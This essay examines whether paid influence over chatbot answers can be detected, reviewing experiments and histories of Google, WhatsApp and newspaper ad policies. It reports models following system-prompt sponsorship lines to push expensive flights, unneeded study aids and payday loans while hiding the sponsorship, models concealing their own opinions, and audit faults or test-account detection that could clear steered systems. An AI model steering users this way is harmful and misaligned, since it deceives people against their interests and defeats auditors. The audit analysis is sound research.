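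Most models changed their recommendations with the user's wealth, but much less consistently with the commission, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Hiding merchants' fees from a model is therefore weak protection if someone can still tell it whom to favour. Even when the user could afford neither ticket, the models recommended the expensive one 31.5% of the time on average.

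The exact wording of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference. Adding a sentence that told the model to act only in the customer's best interests made many models recommend the sponsor less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. An instruction in the system prompt to put users first is therefore poor evidence that the model will do so.

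### Study aids and payday loans

In the last two experiments, the system prompt asked the model to promote certain companies only when it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. One group of users wanted help with a maths problem. All the models tried to solve it, but many also promoted a sponsored study service that the user no longer needed. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47% of replies, Gemini 3 Pro in 39% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, while GPT-5.1 never did.

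The other users were in financial trouble, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost. Nine of the ten models tested recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus did so in at most 1% of replies. All ten had the same instruction, so Claude's refusals show that a model can weigh harm to the user against a sponsor's request.

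The experiments show that one line in a system prompt can often steer a model, so a developer that wanted to sell influence could do so without retraining anything or building a system like AdSteer. The researchers wrote that line themselves, so the experiments do not show that any developer has written one. The setting was a booking website built on someone else's model, a case that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's promise covers. Because the researchers steered the models only through prompts, the results provide little evidence about influence introduced in training.

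### What replicated

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models. Ten had open weights, and the other two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were among the original 23. The main result held. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. All ten open models recommended the sponsored flight more often to richer users.

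The numerical match is looser than Maier and colleagues suggest. They report that GPT-3.5's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsor, the α in the equation, was within four or five percentage points of the original, at 0.81 against 0.86. But their 0.81 is in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of about 69%, while the original 0.86 appears to be a probability. The real gap would then be about 17 points. The finding about wealth and commissions replicated more convincingly. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate at which GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsor by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

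The payday-loan result was even starker. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. However, the researchers scored these replies by searching for keywords such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans also counted as a promotion. They read 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few for so precise an estimate, because even if none was a warning, the true share could be as high as 10%.

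### How a faulty test clears a steered model

Maier and colleagues at first got very different numbers, because the original paper's description left out details of the software. They found three faults:

- They had limited the judge, the AI model that classified the replies, to 64 tokens. One judge used them all on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, and the software recorded every reply as "unclear". The rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7%, when the original results had led them to expect about 65%.
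- Some models put their answer in a data field meant for reasoning. The software stored an empty reply, so the sponsored flights in those answers went uncounted.
- The judge could read the model's private reasoning, which repeated the word "sponsoring" from the system prompt. It took this as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of concealment was 3%, against about 96% in the original paper.

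All three faults made the models look more honest than they were. An outside tester who made the same mistakes with a commercial chatbot could clear a developer that was selling influence.

Even when the software works, the result depends on which model judges the replies. On the same 1,000 replies, GPT-4o counted 47% as sponsored recommendations, the open model gpt-oss-120b counted 65%, and the smaller GPT-4o mini counted 71%. A developer and its critics could each pick the judge that suited them. Using one judge to compare two sets of answers reduces this problem, because a judge that overcounts will usually do so in both.

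### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do for themselves by adding one of four short requests to the user's message. The most effective request, about thirty tokens long, was to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. It cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. The result was nearly the same under all three judges. Asking the model to drop its role and act as an independent adviser left the open models' rate at 20%.

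The table may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The request for a table also included an instruction to choose by price, and another of the four requests, for the cheapest acceptable flight with no mention of a table, cut the open models' rate to 2.4%. The researchers did not test a table without the instruction about price. A user choosing a mattress or a doctor would have to supply some other rule, because the cheapest choice may not be the best. A table also can't help if the developer has already removed the sponsor's rivals from the search results.

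Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products, arguing that someone who urgently needs rent money is in no position to compare offers. They did not measure this, because they tried the four requests only on flights. A table might help a desperate borrower a little, but if it listed only payday lenders, the borrower could not use it to find another kind of loan.

### Three comparisons for an outsider

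The researchers in these experiments knew what the system prompt said. Someone testing ChatGPT from outside does not, and has to infer from differences between answers whether anyone paid to influence them. The tester can make three comparisons, each of which can miss steering that another would catch.

The simplest comparison is between accounts with ads and accounts without them, for which the tester does not need to know who the advertisers are. If the ad-free account is a paid one, a difference in answers may have an innocent cause, since paid accounts can come with different models and tools. The comparison cannot detect a bias in model weights that both accounts share. It also cannot be used for products without an ad-free version. Qiu and Mei note, for instance, that Google puts ads into AI Overviews by default for all users.

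A tester can instead compare answers from before and after a company starts to advertise. This can reveal a bias in shared weights if the developer retrained the model between the two dates. But other changes during that time can also affect the answers. The developer updates its model and search system, and a company that starts buying ads may launch a new product or publicity campaign in the same month. A developer can also change a model without renaming it. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, and that the change partly explains why the model recommended the sponsor less often in their tests.

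The tester also needs answers saved from the earlier date, because last year's chatbot can no longer be queried. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, notes that OpenAI's ad test reached Canada, Australia and New Zealand only after 26 March 2026, more than six weeks after it began in the United States. Someone who had saved American and Canadian answers during those weeks could have checked whether only the American ones changed. This comparison would still have missed any change to model weights used in both countries.

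The remaining option is to compare advertisers with similar companies that do not advertise, using the same model on the same day. This comparison does detect a bias in shared weights, because the bias favours one group over the other. But companies that buy ads tend to be larger and to have more reviews online, so a model may favour them even if nobody has paid for influence. The two groups will also look more alike than they should if some of the supposed non-advertisers are secretly paying for influence.

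| Where payment enters | Accounts with and without ads | Before and after signing | Advertisers and non-advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | Misses it | Catches it only if retraining falls between the dates | Can catch it |
| System prompt | Catches it only if the two accounts have different prompts | Can catch it | Can catch it |
| Search or product ranking | Misses it if both accounts use the same ranking | Can catch it | Can catch it |
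| Staff rewarded for merchants' revenue | Misses it if both accounts get the same product | Likely to miss it, because the drift is gradual | Can catch it |
| Choice of tokens | Catches it only if the developer steers one account type | Can catch it | Can catch it |

Combining the last two comparisons rules out some innocent explanations. Suppose a chatbot recommends a group of mattress brands in 30% of relevant answers before they begin advertising and in 36% afterwards. Over the same period, similar brands that never advertised go from 30% to 33%. An update to the model could explain the 3 points that both groups gained, which leaves 3 points that need another explanation.

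A trade association, for example, could pay for framing that favours foam. To detect this, the tester would have to compare how often the answers recommend foam of any brand, as well as count brand names.

### How many answers a test needs

A chatbot gives different answers to the same question, so a small difference between two sets of answers may be chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and aim for an 80% chance of finding a real one of a given size. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates of recommendation, the number of answers needed in each set is

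n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a rise from 30% to 40% takes about 350 answers in each set, a rise from 30% to 33% takes about 3,760, and a rise from 30% to 31% takes about 33,000. A bias one-tenth the size takes nearly a hundred times as many answers to detect, so a developer that sold influence sparingly would be hard to catch.

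These are minimum figures. The formula assumes independent answers, and thousands of replies to one question about mattresses reveal little about other questions, so a good test needs many different prompts. Combining the two comparisons, as in the mattress example, requires four sets of answers instead of two and roughly doubles the size of each set, so detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 30,000 answers in total.

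A tester who checks 100 brands at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms if nobody has paid. Dividing the 5% risk among the 100 brands solves this, but detecting a 3-point rise then takes about 8,950 answers per set instead of 3,760.

A research group can afford to ask tens of thousands of questions, but the developer may notice them. A developer that recognised the test accounts could give them unsteered answers, and a tester cannot confirm that other users get the same model. An auditor inside the company could avoid much of this problem by removing the payment and running the same questions again.

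### Steering that nobody paid for

Even a large, statistically significant tilt may have nothing to do with money. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) studied how models' own opinions affect their advice. The researchers, who work at Amazon, asked six models 220 questions with no correct answer, on subjects including public policy, moral dilemmas and choices between software tools.

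The researchers first made each model choose a side. In fresh conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side, discuss the question as a hypothetical, or advise a user who faced the decision and leaned one way. Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the tested model had chosen.

Each question produced one score for a user who leaned towards the model's side and one for a user who leaned the other way. The average of the two scores measures the pull of the model's own opinion, and half the difference measures the pull of the user's. If the scores are +3 for the user who agrees with the model and −1 for the user who disagrees, the model's opinion has a pull of 1 and the user's has a pull of 2. For a model that only followed the user, the pulls would be 0 and 4.

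All six models argued for whichever side they were asked to at nearly full strength, whatever their own position, but they differed when asked to help someone decide. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B usually reached no verdict. The standard industry test for one-sidedness, which is to ask a model to make the case for each side, would have missed these differences. Someone looking for paid steering should therefore ask for advice, as a customer would.

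In the hypothetical discussions, when the model disagreed with the user's position, 46% of replies criticised it one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the model agreed. The models rarely mentioned their opinions. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed this in 42% of such replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9% and Muse Glimmer in none.

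One of the questions was whether a small team should use REST or GraphQL, two ways for programs to exchange data. Qwen preferred REST, and when a user who leaned towards GraphQL asked for help deciding, it argued for REST. If REST were a company's product, this would look just like paid steering. A tester therefore has to show that the bias changed when the payments did, or that it matches the list of payers more closely than the model's ordinary preferences would. Looking inside the model would not settle the matter either, because that can reveal a preference but not where it came from. Pradhan and colleagues could tell from Ministral's internal activity, with 88% accuracy, which side it favoured on policy questions, even though its answers took the user's side.

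Sometimes a payment tilts the answer but goes to someone other than the developer. Many AI agents call outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 openly accessible servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on 579 of them, or 0.57%. When they queried the servers, 226 returned ads, and only 9.3% of those ads carried an explicit label. Most of the ads they could trace came from the server's own operator, typically as links that earn the operator a commission. An agent that reads an unlabelled ad may recommend the product without detecting that anyone paid. The practice is still rare, but a tester who found the resulting tilt could blame a developer that had received nothing.

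### Software that looks for ads

A different approach is to examine one answer at a time for advertising language. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained several detectors on 44,727 answers from AI search engines, including 13,996 into which language models had inserted an ad. To test whether advertisers could evade the detectors, the researchers then had models write new ads in different styles, including covert ones that mentioned a product while hiding the promotion.

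The table shows the share of ads that four of the detectors found. The hardest case combined newer ad-writing models with covert ads that gave rational reasons to buy.

| Detector | Ads like those in its training data | Covert ads with rational reasons, from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, judging pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, judging pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
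| Random forest, a lightweight method | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The best detector did very well, but ads were far more common in the test than they would be in secret steering. About 31% of the test answers contained an ad, and the detector wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of the clean answers. If only one answer in 1,000 contained a paid mention, then among 100,000 answers the detector would find nearly all of the 100 paid ones but also flag around 220 clean ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

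The detectors also learned from ads that a model had added to a finished answer. Paid steering can change which of two ordinary recommendations comes first, or leave a rival out, without adding any promotional text. Heineking and colleagues expect detectors that look for self-contained passages to do worse when a system biases the choice of tokens throughout an answer. The "clean" answers came from commercial services such as Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity. If any of those services had been selling influence, the detectors would have learned to treat the influenced answers as normal.

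### Whether users notice

Users do not reliably notice ads in a chatbot's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied how people perceived personalised ads placed in such answers. According to the summary by Pouryousef and colleagues, users often failed to recognise the ads even when the answer disclosed them. A drop in quality would not necessarily reveal the ads either, because prompting the models to advertise lowered their scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

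People also suspect paid placements without good evidence. In January 2026, before ChatGPT began showing ads, *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) described rampant speculation among users who believed ChatGPT's answers already contained paid placements. User complaints could therefore miss real steering and also cause an undeserved scandal for an honest developer.

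### The measurement of ChatGPT's ads

The audit that Friedler and colleagues described for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, used 91 simulated accounts to study the real ChatGPT rather than a model under researchers' instructions. Pouryousef and colleagues, who knew of no other audit of ads in a working chatbot, report that it found the ads below ChatGPT's response and separate from the generated text, which supports OpenAI's promise about placement. But the audit measured only the ads, so it provides no evidence for or against answer independence.

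## Promises resting on reputation: Google search and WhatsApp

Because outside tests can miss paid steering, people who use ChatGPT or Claude largely have to rely on the developers' fear of losing customers. Google and WhatsApp made similar promises years earlier, also without an outside check. Google told the public that nobody could buy a place in its search results, and WhatsApp's founders refused to carry ads. Both companies later had the chance to earn billions by abandoning those promises.

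### Brin and Page's warning

Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their prototype search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). In an appendix on advertising, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They thought a search engine that took money for phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

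Brin and Page thought the market would probably tolerate bias that was less blatant than OpenText's. That search engine had reportedly sold companies the top position for particular searches, and it ceased to be viable after an uproar. A search engine could instead add a little to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from those of competitors, which would be very difficult to detect but could still have a significant effect on the market.

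They also described a bias that no advertiser had paid for. A major search engine failed to return a large airline's home page when someone searched for the airline's name. The airline had placed an expensive ad on that search, which better results would have made unnecessary. This could have happened without anyone hiding the page on purpose, because the engine's staff had little reason to fix the problem. A chatbot that carries ads could likewise give its developer little reason to improve an answer when a better one would make an ad unnecessary. An auditor looking for payments tied to answers would miss this bias because there would be no such payments.

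Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and "in the academic realm". They founded a company instead, and by 2004 most of its revenue came from advertising.

### The founders' letter of 2004

Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, included in the registration statement for the company's first public sale of shares, called the search results "unbiased and objective" and stated that Google accepted no payment for them, or for "inclusion or more frequent updating". It compared Google to a well-run newspaper, where the ads are clear and advertisers' payments do not influence the articles. OpenAI now makes almost the same distinction between ChatGPT's ads and its answers.

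The letter described what Google did in 2004 but didn't promise that it would always do so. The founders relied on their own voting control to protect the company's independence. New investors got shares with one vote each, while many existing shareholders held shares with ten. Page, Brin and the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, would together have 37.6% of the votes, and all the executives and directors would have 61.4%. This would make it hard for outside shareholders to force Google to sell its results, but it didn't protect users if the founders changed their minds.

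### Paid inclusion and the shopping results

In paid inclusion, a company pays for its pages to appear in a search engine's results, but the payment doesn't guarantee a high position. Search Engine Land's *Google Product Search To Become Google Shopping, Use Pay-To-Play Model* quotes a broad definition of the term from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It covers services that list only paying sites, mix paying and non-paying sites, or visit paying sites sooner or more often. The founders' letter had ruled out payment for inclusion or for faster updating.

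Google launched its product search in December 2002 under the name Froogle and let merchants appear free of charge. In its 2004 share filing, Google said that users could therefore be confident that the results were relevant and unbiased.

In May 2012 Google announced that merchants would have to pay to appear in its shopping results. From 17 October, Google (2012) confirmed, American shopping results came only from advertisers, and Google ranked them by relevance "with bidding as an additional factor". Merchants were therefore paying both to be included and for a better chance of a high position. Search Engine Land reported that this was the first time Google had turned a free search product into an all-paid one. In June 2013 Google extended the system to eleven more countries (Google, 2013). A mattress shop that refused to pay could still appear in the ordinary web results, but not in the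 shopping results, even if it had the lowest price.

In its announcement, Google (2012) mainly argued that merchants with a commercial relationship would keep their prices and stock information up to date. The free service did have a problem of this kind, as some merchants were still leaving tax and shipping costs out of their listings well past Google's deadline for including them. A merchant expelled from a free service could easily come back, while one with a paid account had more to lose. But a flat fee or a deposit would also have given merchants something to lose, without letting bids affect the order of listings.

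Danny Sullivan, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, pointed out that Google once treated paid inclusion as a kind of evil. Google replied that the term had historically meant paid results that looked like organic ones, but that it would make the difference very clear to users. Sullivan called the new service "textbook paid inclusion" because the FTC's definition explicitly covers services that list only those who pay.

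Sullivan had the stronger argument about the term. Google was right that a label makes paid listings less deceptive, but in 2004 it had argued for Froogle on grounds of relevance and bias, and shoppers can't tell from a label which merchants are missing. Google let unpaid listings back into its shopping results in 2020, again by its own decision.

Google kept its promise about "search results" by moving product listings out of that category. An AI developer could do something similar. Suppose ChatGPT stopped recommending mattresses in its own text and referred users to a labelled shopping panel filled by paying merchants. OpenAI could still say that ads did not influence ChatGPT's answers, but users would no longer get an organic answer to their question.

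### How the labels faded

Google's defence depended on users being able to tell paid results from unpaid ones. The table, based on Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results*, shows how Google's labelling of text ads changed.

| Year | How Google marked text ads |
|---|---|
| Before 2007 | Blue background |
| 2007 | Yellow background |
| 2008–2011 | Briefly green, then yellow again, violet from 2010 and yellow again in 2011 |
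| 2013 | Paler yellow background, then tests with no background colour |
| 2014 | A small yellow "Ad" label beside each ad |
| 2016 | A green label, matching the web addresses shown in ads and ordinary results |
| 2017 | Green text with a thin green border |
| 2019 | Black text without a border, on phones |
| January 2020 | The same label on desktop computers, with websites' icons in the matching position beside ordinary results |

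Some of the early changes did not make ads harder to recognise. When Google switched the ad box to yellow, it also stopped treating a click anywhere in the box as a click on the ad (Google, 2007), which presumably reduced accidental clicks. A clearer trend towards less recognisable ads began in 2013. That year the FTC asked search engines for more prominent shading or borders, but by December Google was testing ads with no shading.

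Google said the green label was meant to reduce the number of colours on small screens. It also reported that in tests of the 2019 design, most users found it easier to identify websites and more than two-thirds found it easier to scan the results quickly. Neither finding shows whether users could pick out the ads. Edelman (2014) argued in *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* that removing the distinctive colours confused users and increased clicks on ads, and therefore Google's revenue, with no compensating public benefit.

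The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), found that only 51% of British adults who use search engines could identify sponsored links. The figure was 59% for people over 65 and 37% for those aged 16 to 24. According to Ofcom's summary, the links were the top results of a Google search.

A single survey can't show how much of this confusion the design changes caused, because there is no comparable figure from the years when ads had coloured backgrounds. Google had also made its labels somewhat clearer by the time of the survey, replacing "Ad" with a bold "Sponsored" on a separate line, as Search Engine Land's *Google Ads label is now a bold black text Sponsored label* describes. In a newer design, Google groups text ads under a larger heading that stays visible as the user scrolls, and adds a button to hide them. But if about half of users cannot recognise the ads, many will click on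 a paid result believing Google ranked it on merit, even if no payment affects the organic results.

### Whether payment ever moved an ordinary result

Google says in its company principles that it never manipulates rankings to favour partners and that "no one can buy better PageRank". PageRank is a score based on the links between web pages. When Google began charging for shopping listings, it said that the ranking of its ordinary web results would not change. No public evidence shows that a payment has ever changed that ranking.

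The lack of evidence that Google has secretly sold organic rankings is some reason to believe it hasn't, since any buyer could expose the sale and website owners watch their rankings closely. But outsiders cannot run Google's ranking system with and without a payment, and they could easily miss the small adjustments to scores that Brin and Page described. Google may also have had less reason to sell organic results because it could sell labelled positions just above them. OpenAI now has a similar alternative in its labelled ads.

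Complaints that Google ranks its own services above those of rivals concern self-preferencing, not paid steering. The difference narrowed in 2012, however, because Google placed boxes of shopping listings among its regular results and only paying merchants could appear in them. Such a box can push the ordinary results down the page, where users are less likely to reach them, without changing their order.

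### WhatsApp's case against ads

Jan Koum and Brian Acton founded the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009, after a combined 20 years at Yahoo, where their work included helping to sell ads. Koum explained their objections to advertising in a 2012 post, which Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) reprinted in full. He wrote that at every company that sells ads, a significant part of the engineering team spends its days improving data mining and collecting personal information. WhatsApp's engineers, he said, could spend all their time fixing bugs and adding features. Anthropic's argument for keeping Claude free of ads also depends on how advertising affects what a company's staff work towards.

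WhatsApp gave users a free first year and then charged about $1 a year. The fee made its promise not to run ads easier to believe, because the company had another way to earn money. New users also saw a link to the founders' explanation when they first downloaded the app. According to an investor quoted by Fortune (2025), Koum kept a note from Acton taped to his desk that read "No Ads! No Games! No Gimmicks!"

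### The sale to Facebook

In February 2014 WhatsApp's founders agreed to sell the company for $19 billion to Facebook, which made its money from advertising. WhatsApp then had 450 million users and revenue of about $20 million a year. Even if every user had paid $1 a year and the service had cost nothing to run, Facebook would have needed 42 years to earn back the price. Acton later said in a talk at Stanford (Fortune, 2019) that a billion users would bring in $1 billion a year, while companies like Facebook wanted "multibillions". He also said that he had investors to consider, held only a minority stake, and lacked "the full clout to say no".

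On the day of the sale, WhatsApp told users in a statement reproduced by NDTV that nothing would change for them and that they could count on "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication". A month later, Koum wrote in WhatsApp's *Setting the record straight* that the company's values and principles would not change.

WhatsApp's founders, Koum and Acton, also had a contractual protection, which was stronger than a public statement. *Negotiation in the news*, an article from Harvard's Program on Negotiation based on Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a clause in their contracts that applied if Facebook introduced "additional monetization initiatives" such as ads. They could then leave and immediately receive the shares they would otherwise have had to stay to earn.

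The clause resembles the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, but Facebook had little at stake. It already owed the founders those shares if they stayed until November 2018, so breaking the promise would mainly have meant paying them sooner and losing their services. Users had no rights under the clause, and it did not prevent Facebook from introducing ads after the founders left.

WhatsApp dropped its annual fee in January 2016, partly because many users had no debit or credit card, according to Fortune (2016). This removed the income that had let it operate without ads, although Koum said the company would look for other sources, such as a service connecting businesses with their customers. That August, WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook. Griffin (2016), in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*, explained users' anger by referring to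 the founders' 2012 post.

Facebook's leaders rejected the founders' ideas for raising revenue as insufficient and pressed them to accept ads. Acton resigned in September 2017. He tried to use the contract clause to get his shares early, but gave up when Facebook threatened to fight him. Facebook had not yet put ads in WhatsApp, so the two sides could have disputed whether the condition had been met. He lost shares worth about $900 million according to the Wall Street Journal, or about $850 million according to Fox Business's *WhatsApp co-founder calls himself 'sellout' for $22B Facebook deal*.

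Koum left in April 2018 and gave up about $400 million. Estimates of his loss vary more widely, and the headline of Fortune's *WhatsApp Co-Founder Jan Koum Is Leaving Facebook* (2018) put it at a possible $1 billion. By the Journal's figures, the two men who had opposed ads forfeited about $1.3 billion in shares to Facebook, which had wanted ads.

### Ads in the Updates tab

Facebook, by then renamed Meta, waited until seven years after Koum's departure to put ads in WhatsApp. On 16 June 2025, WhatsApp (2025) announced ads in Status, a feature for posts that disappear, and paid promotion for channels, which let organisations and public figures broadcast to followers. Both appear in the Updates tab, which is separate from personal chats and had 1.5 billion daily users. To choose ads, WhatsApp uses a person's location, language, followed channels and reactions to earlier ads. If the person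 has linked WhatsApp to Meta's Accounts Center, it also uses ad preferences and information from their other Meta accounts.

The founders had rejected advertising altogether, but the 2014 assurance covered only ads "interrupting your communication". In 2025 WhatsApp said it had long planned to build a business that did not interrupt personal chats. Read literally, the assurance still held, because people could message their friends without seeing an ad. However, NDTV reported that businesses could now pay to rank their channels higher in the channel directory's search results, with a "sponsored" label.

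WhatsApp stayed free of ads for eleven years under an owner whose business depended on them, and for most of that time at least one founder was gone. When ads came, users could see them. Users could also see if Anthropic broke its ad-free pledge, but the pledge has the same weakness as WhatsApp's, since later management could confine it to one part of the product. Pixel Envy's blog post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* predicts that Anthropic will one day carry ads in its products, though perhaps not in "Claude" specifically.

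### What the companies lost

Google and WhatsApp weakened their promises without visible harm to their businesses, which suggests that reputation alone is not enough to hold a company to its promises. Google's quarterly revenue grew from about $800 million when it went public in 2004 to $16 billion ten years later, according to Fortune (2014). Merchants accepted the shopping change and were promoting over a billion products by May 2013. WhatsApp grew from 450 million users at the time of the sale to nearly 3 billion in June 2025, according to City St George's, a London university. The university's article warned that ads were risky for a service so closely associated with privacy, but Meta later made them available worldwide, as WABetaInfo reported.

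These figures do not prove that breaking a promise does a company no harm. Google might have grown faster if it had kept its promise, and many users may have liked the new shopping results. Nearly all of WhatsApp's growth came before the ads, although much of it came after the announcement about data sharing. Still, any customers that either company lost over these changes were too few to stop it growing.

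WhatsApp's users also had a special reason to stay, because leaving meant losing an easy way to reach the friends who remained. Someone who distrusts ChatGPT can ask another chatbot the same question within a minute, so OpenAI may have more to fear from disappointed users than WhatsApp did. But most of Google's users stayed even though they could switch just as easily.

Reputation did restrain Google once. When the January 2020 design made ads and ordinary results look alike on desktop computers, the backlash was broad and Google retreated almost immediately. Users saw that change all at once, whereas the earlier changes to the labels came one or two at a time over more than a decade, and people judged each new design against the one before it.

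Google and WhatsApp also announced their main changes, so the chance of discovery, p, was effectively 1. Deterrence then depended only on whether the loss, L, exceeded the gain, G, and both companies evidently judged that it did not. A developer that secretly sold influence over its answers would have a lower p, but its L might be much higher, since customers may forgive an unpopular policy more easily than a deception. OpenText's collapse fits that view, but the account of it comes from Brin and Page, who were building a rival search engine and offered no evidence that the uproar alone caused the failure.

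## Editorial separation: newspapers, magazines and Consumer Reports

When Google's founders promised in 2004 that nobody could buy its search results, they compared the company to a well-run newspaper. Newspapers have dealt for much longer with the problem of selling advertising to companies that their reporters cover. In 1999 advertisers supplied about 80% of most American newspapers' revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Journalism Is a Very Different Business*. Newspapers try to protect their articles through editorial separation, the rules and reporting lines that keep those who sell advertising from influencing those who write. A developer that shows ads beside a chatbot's answers could adopt similar rules.

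### How a newsroom keeps advertisers out

Journalists call the barrier between the newsroom and advertising sales "the wall". Reporters answer to editors, sales staff answer to business managers, and the two chains of command meet only near the top of the company. Advertisers can't review articles before publication. Most editors also refuse to give the paper's sales staff a list of planned stories with the reporters' names, because someone who knows which reporter is writing about an advertiser can pressure that reporter.

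The advertising department may produce its own articles, called advertorials. The advertiser controls their content, and the paper labels them as advertising. Conflict-of-interest rules cover investments, gifts and business ties, and careful papers avoid even the appearance of a conflict. Some papers employ a public editor, who investigates readers' complaints and publishes the findings in the paper. But the public editor is an employee, and the paper can abolish the post.

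Readers can sometimes see a newspaper lose money over a story, even though they can't see who its editors report to. Home builders withdrew at least a million dollars of advertising from the Chicago Tribune after it reported that their brochures exaggerated. A health care network in Massachusetts cancelled all its ads in the Berkshire Eagle for a year. Both papers continued their critical coverage. These losses are better evidence of independence than a written policy, because a paper that sold its coverage would have avoided them.

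Other papers gave in to advertisers. In 1999 the trade magazine Editor & Publisher surveyed 105 editors and 60 publishers, and about 9% said they had killed or altered a story that might have hurt an advertiser. The true share may be higher, since this is embarrassing to admit.

### The Staples Center deal

On 10 October 1999 the Los Angeles Times devoted a 168-page issue of its Sunday magazine to the Staples Center, a new sports arena. The paper had agreed to split the profits from the issue's ads with the arena. The fullest account is the paper's own investigation, *Crossing the Line* (1999), by its media critic, David Shaw.

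The deal began as a way to save cash. The arena wanted $2 million to $3 million a year from each of its "founding partners", more than the paper would pay. They settled on about $1.6 million a year for five years, made up of $800,000 in cash, $500,000 in free advertising and an estimated $300,000 from joint projects. The contract did not specify the projects, so a labelled advertorial would have qualified, and the arena's president had one in mind. But the paper's editor, Michael Parks, decided to cover the arena's opening in the Sunday magazine, which the newsroom wrote, and the business staff then used that issue to meet the commitment. Parks said he had not yet heard about the shared profits.

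The publisher, Kathryn Downing, said she had deliberately not told him, because journalists who didn't know about the arrangement could not be influenced by it. Yet her business staff discussed it openly. Most participants in a planning meeting on 4 March agreed that copies of the 23-page contract were available there. One managing editor remembered getting a copy but not looking at it. Parks never read it either, and he defended this even after the scandal: "They don't read our stories. I don't read their contracts."

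The wall therefore helped to hide the deal from the people most likely to stop it. Mark Willes, the chief executive of the paper's parent company, had promised to blow up the wall with a bazooka if necessary, and many journalists blamed him for what followed. Willes thought the two departments had talked too little, and a writer at the journalism institute Poynter (2002) was inclined to agree. Editors at other papers told Shaw that good communication would have prevented such a deal there. An editor needs sole control over the articles but also has to know about any contract that could affect them.

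There is no clear evidence that the arena changed a story. Salon's *Who really broke the L.A. Times-Staples Center story?* (1999) quotes the paper's spokesman as saying that the arena had no editorial involvement and had only asked teams, concessionaires and sponsors to buy ads. The Poynter writer called the stories soft, but journalists who knew nothing about the profits might have written soft stories about a new local landmark anyway. Readers could not tell whether the arena had influenced the stories, and at least one cancelled her subscription.

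The $300,000 was about 0.03% of the paper's yearly advertising revenue, so a publisher who weighed that sum against the damage to the paper's reputation should have rejected the arrangement even if discovery was unlikely. But Downing said she had misunderstood basic journalistic principles, and penalties don't deter people who don't realise they are breaking a rule. The head of advertising, who had more than 20 years in the business, knew about the arrangement by March and objected only that the magazine might not earn enough.

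### How the deal came out

Rival publications exposed the arrangement. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported on 11 October that the arena's president had called the magazine a joint venture. Ten days later New Times Los Angeles, a weekly paper, reported the profit split, citing unnamed sources. The New York Times followed on 26 October, and most journalists at the Los Angeles Times learned of the deal only from that report. These dates come from OC Weekly, another local paper.

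Several editors heard about the shared profits before publication, a few of them more than three weeks ahead, but none proposed to their superiors that the paper disclose the deal or destroy the magazines. Parks thought he had probably found out in mid-September. The printers produced most of the magazine between 21 and 26 September, so he and Downing could have stopped it or printed a notice to readers, but they did neither. Before the affair, many journalists had seen Parks as a safeguard against any compromise of the paper's independence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cooperation Within Times Viewed With Trepidation*.

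Once the story was out, more than 300 of the paper's journalists signed a petition demanding an apology, which Downing gave. Otis Chandler, a former publisher, wrote to the staff that they had been "abused and misused", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Otis Chandler Assails Times’ Top Executives Amid Controversy*. The paper then published Shaw's investigation as a 14-page section. He had interviewed more than 125 people, and a retired managing editor had edited the text. Parks, Downing and Willes did not read it before publication, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Business Deal Done*.

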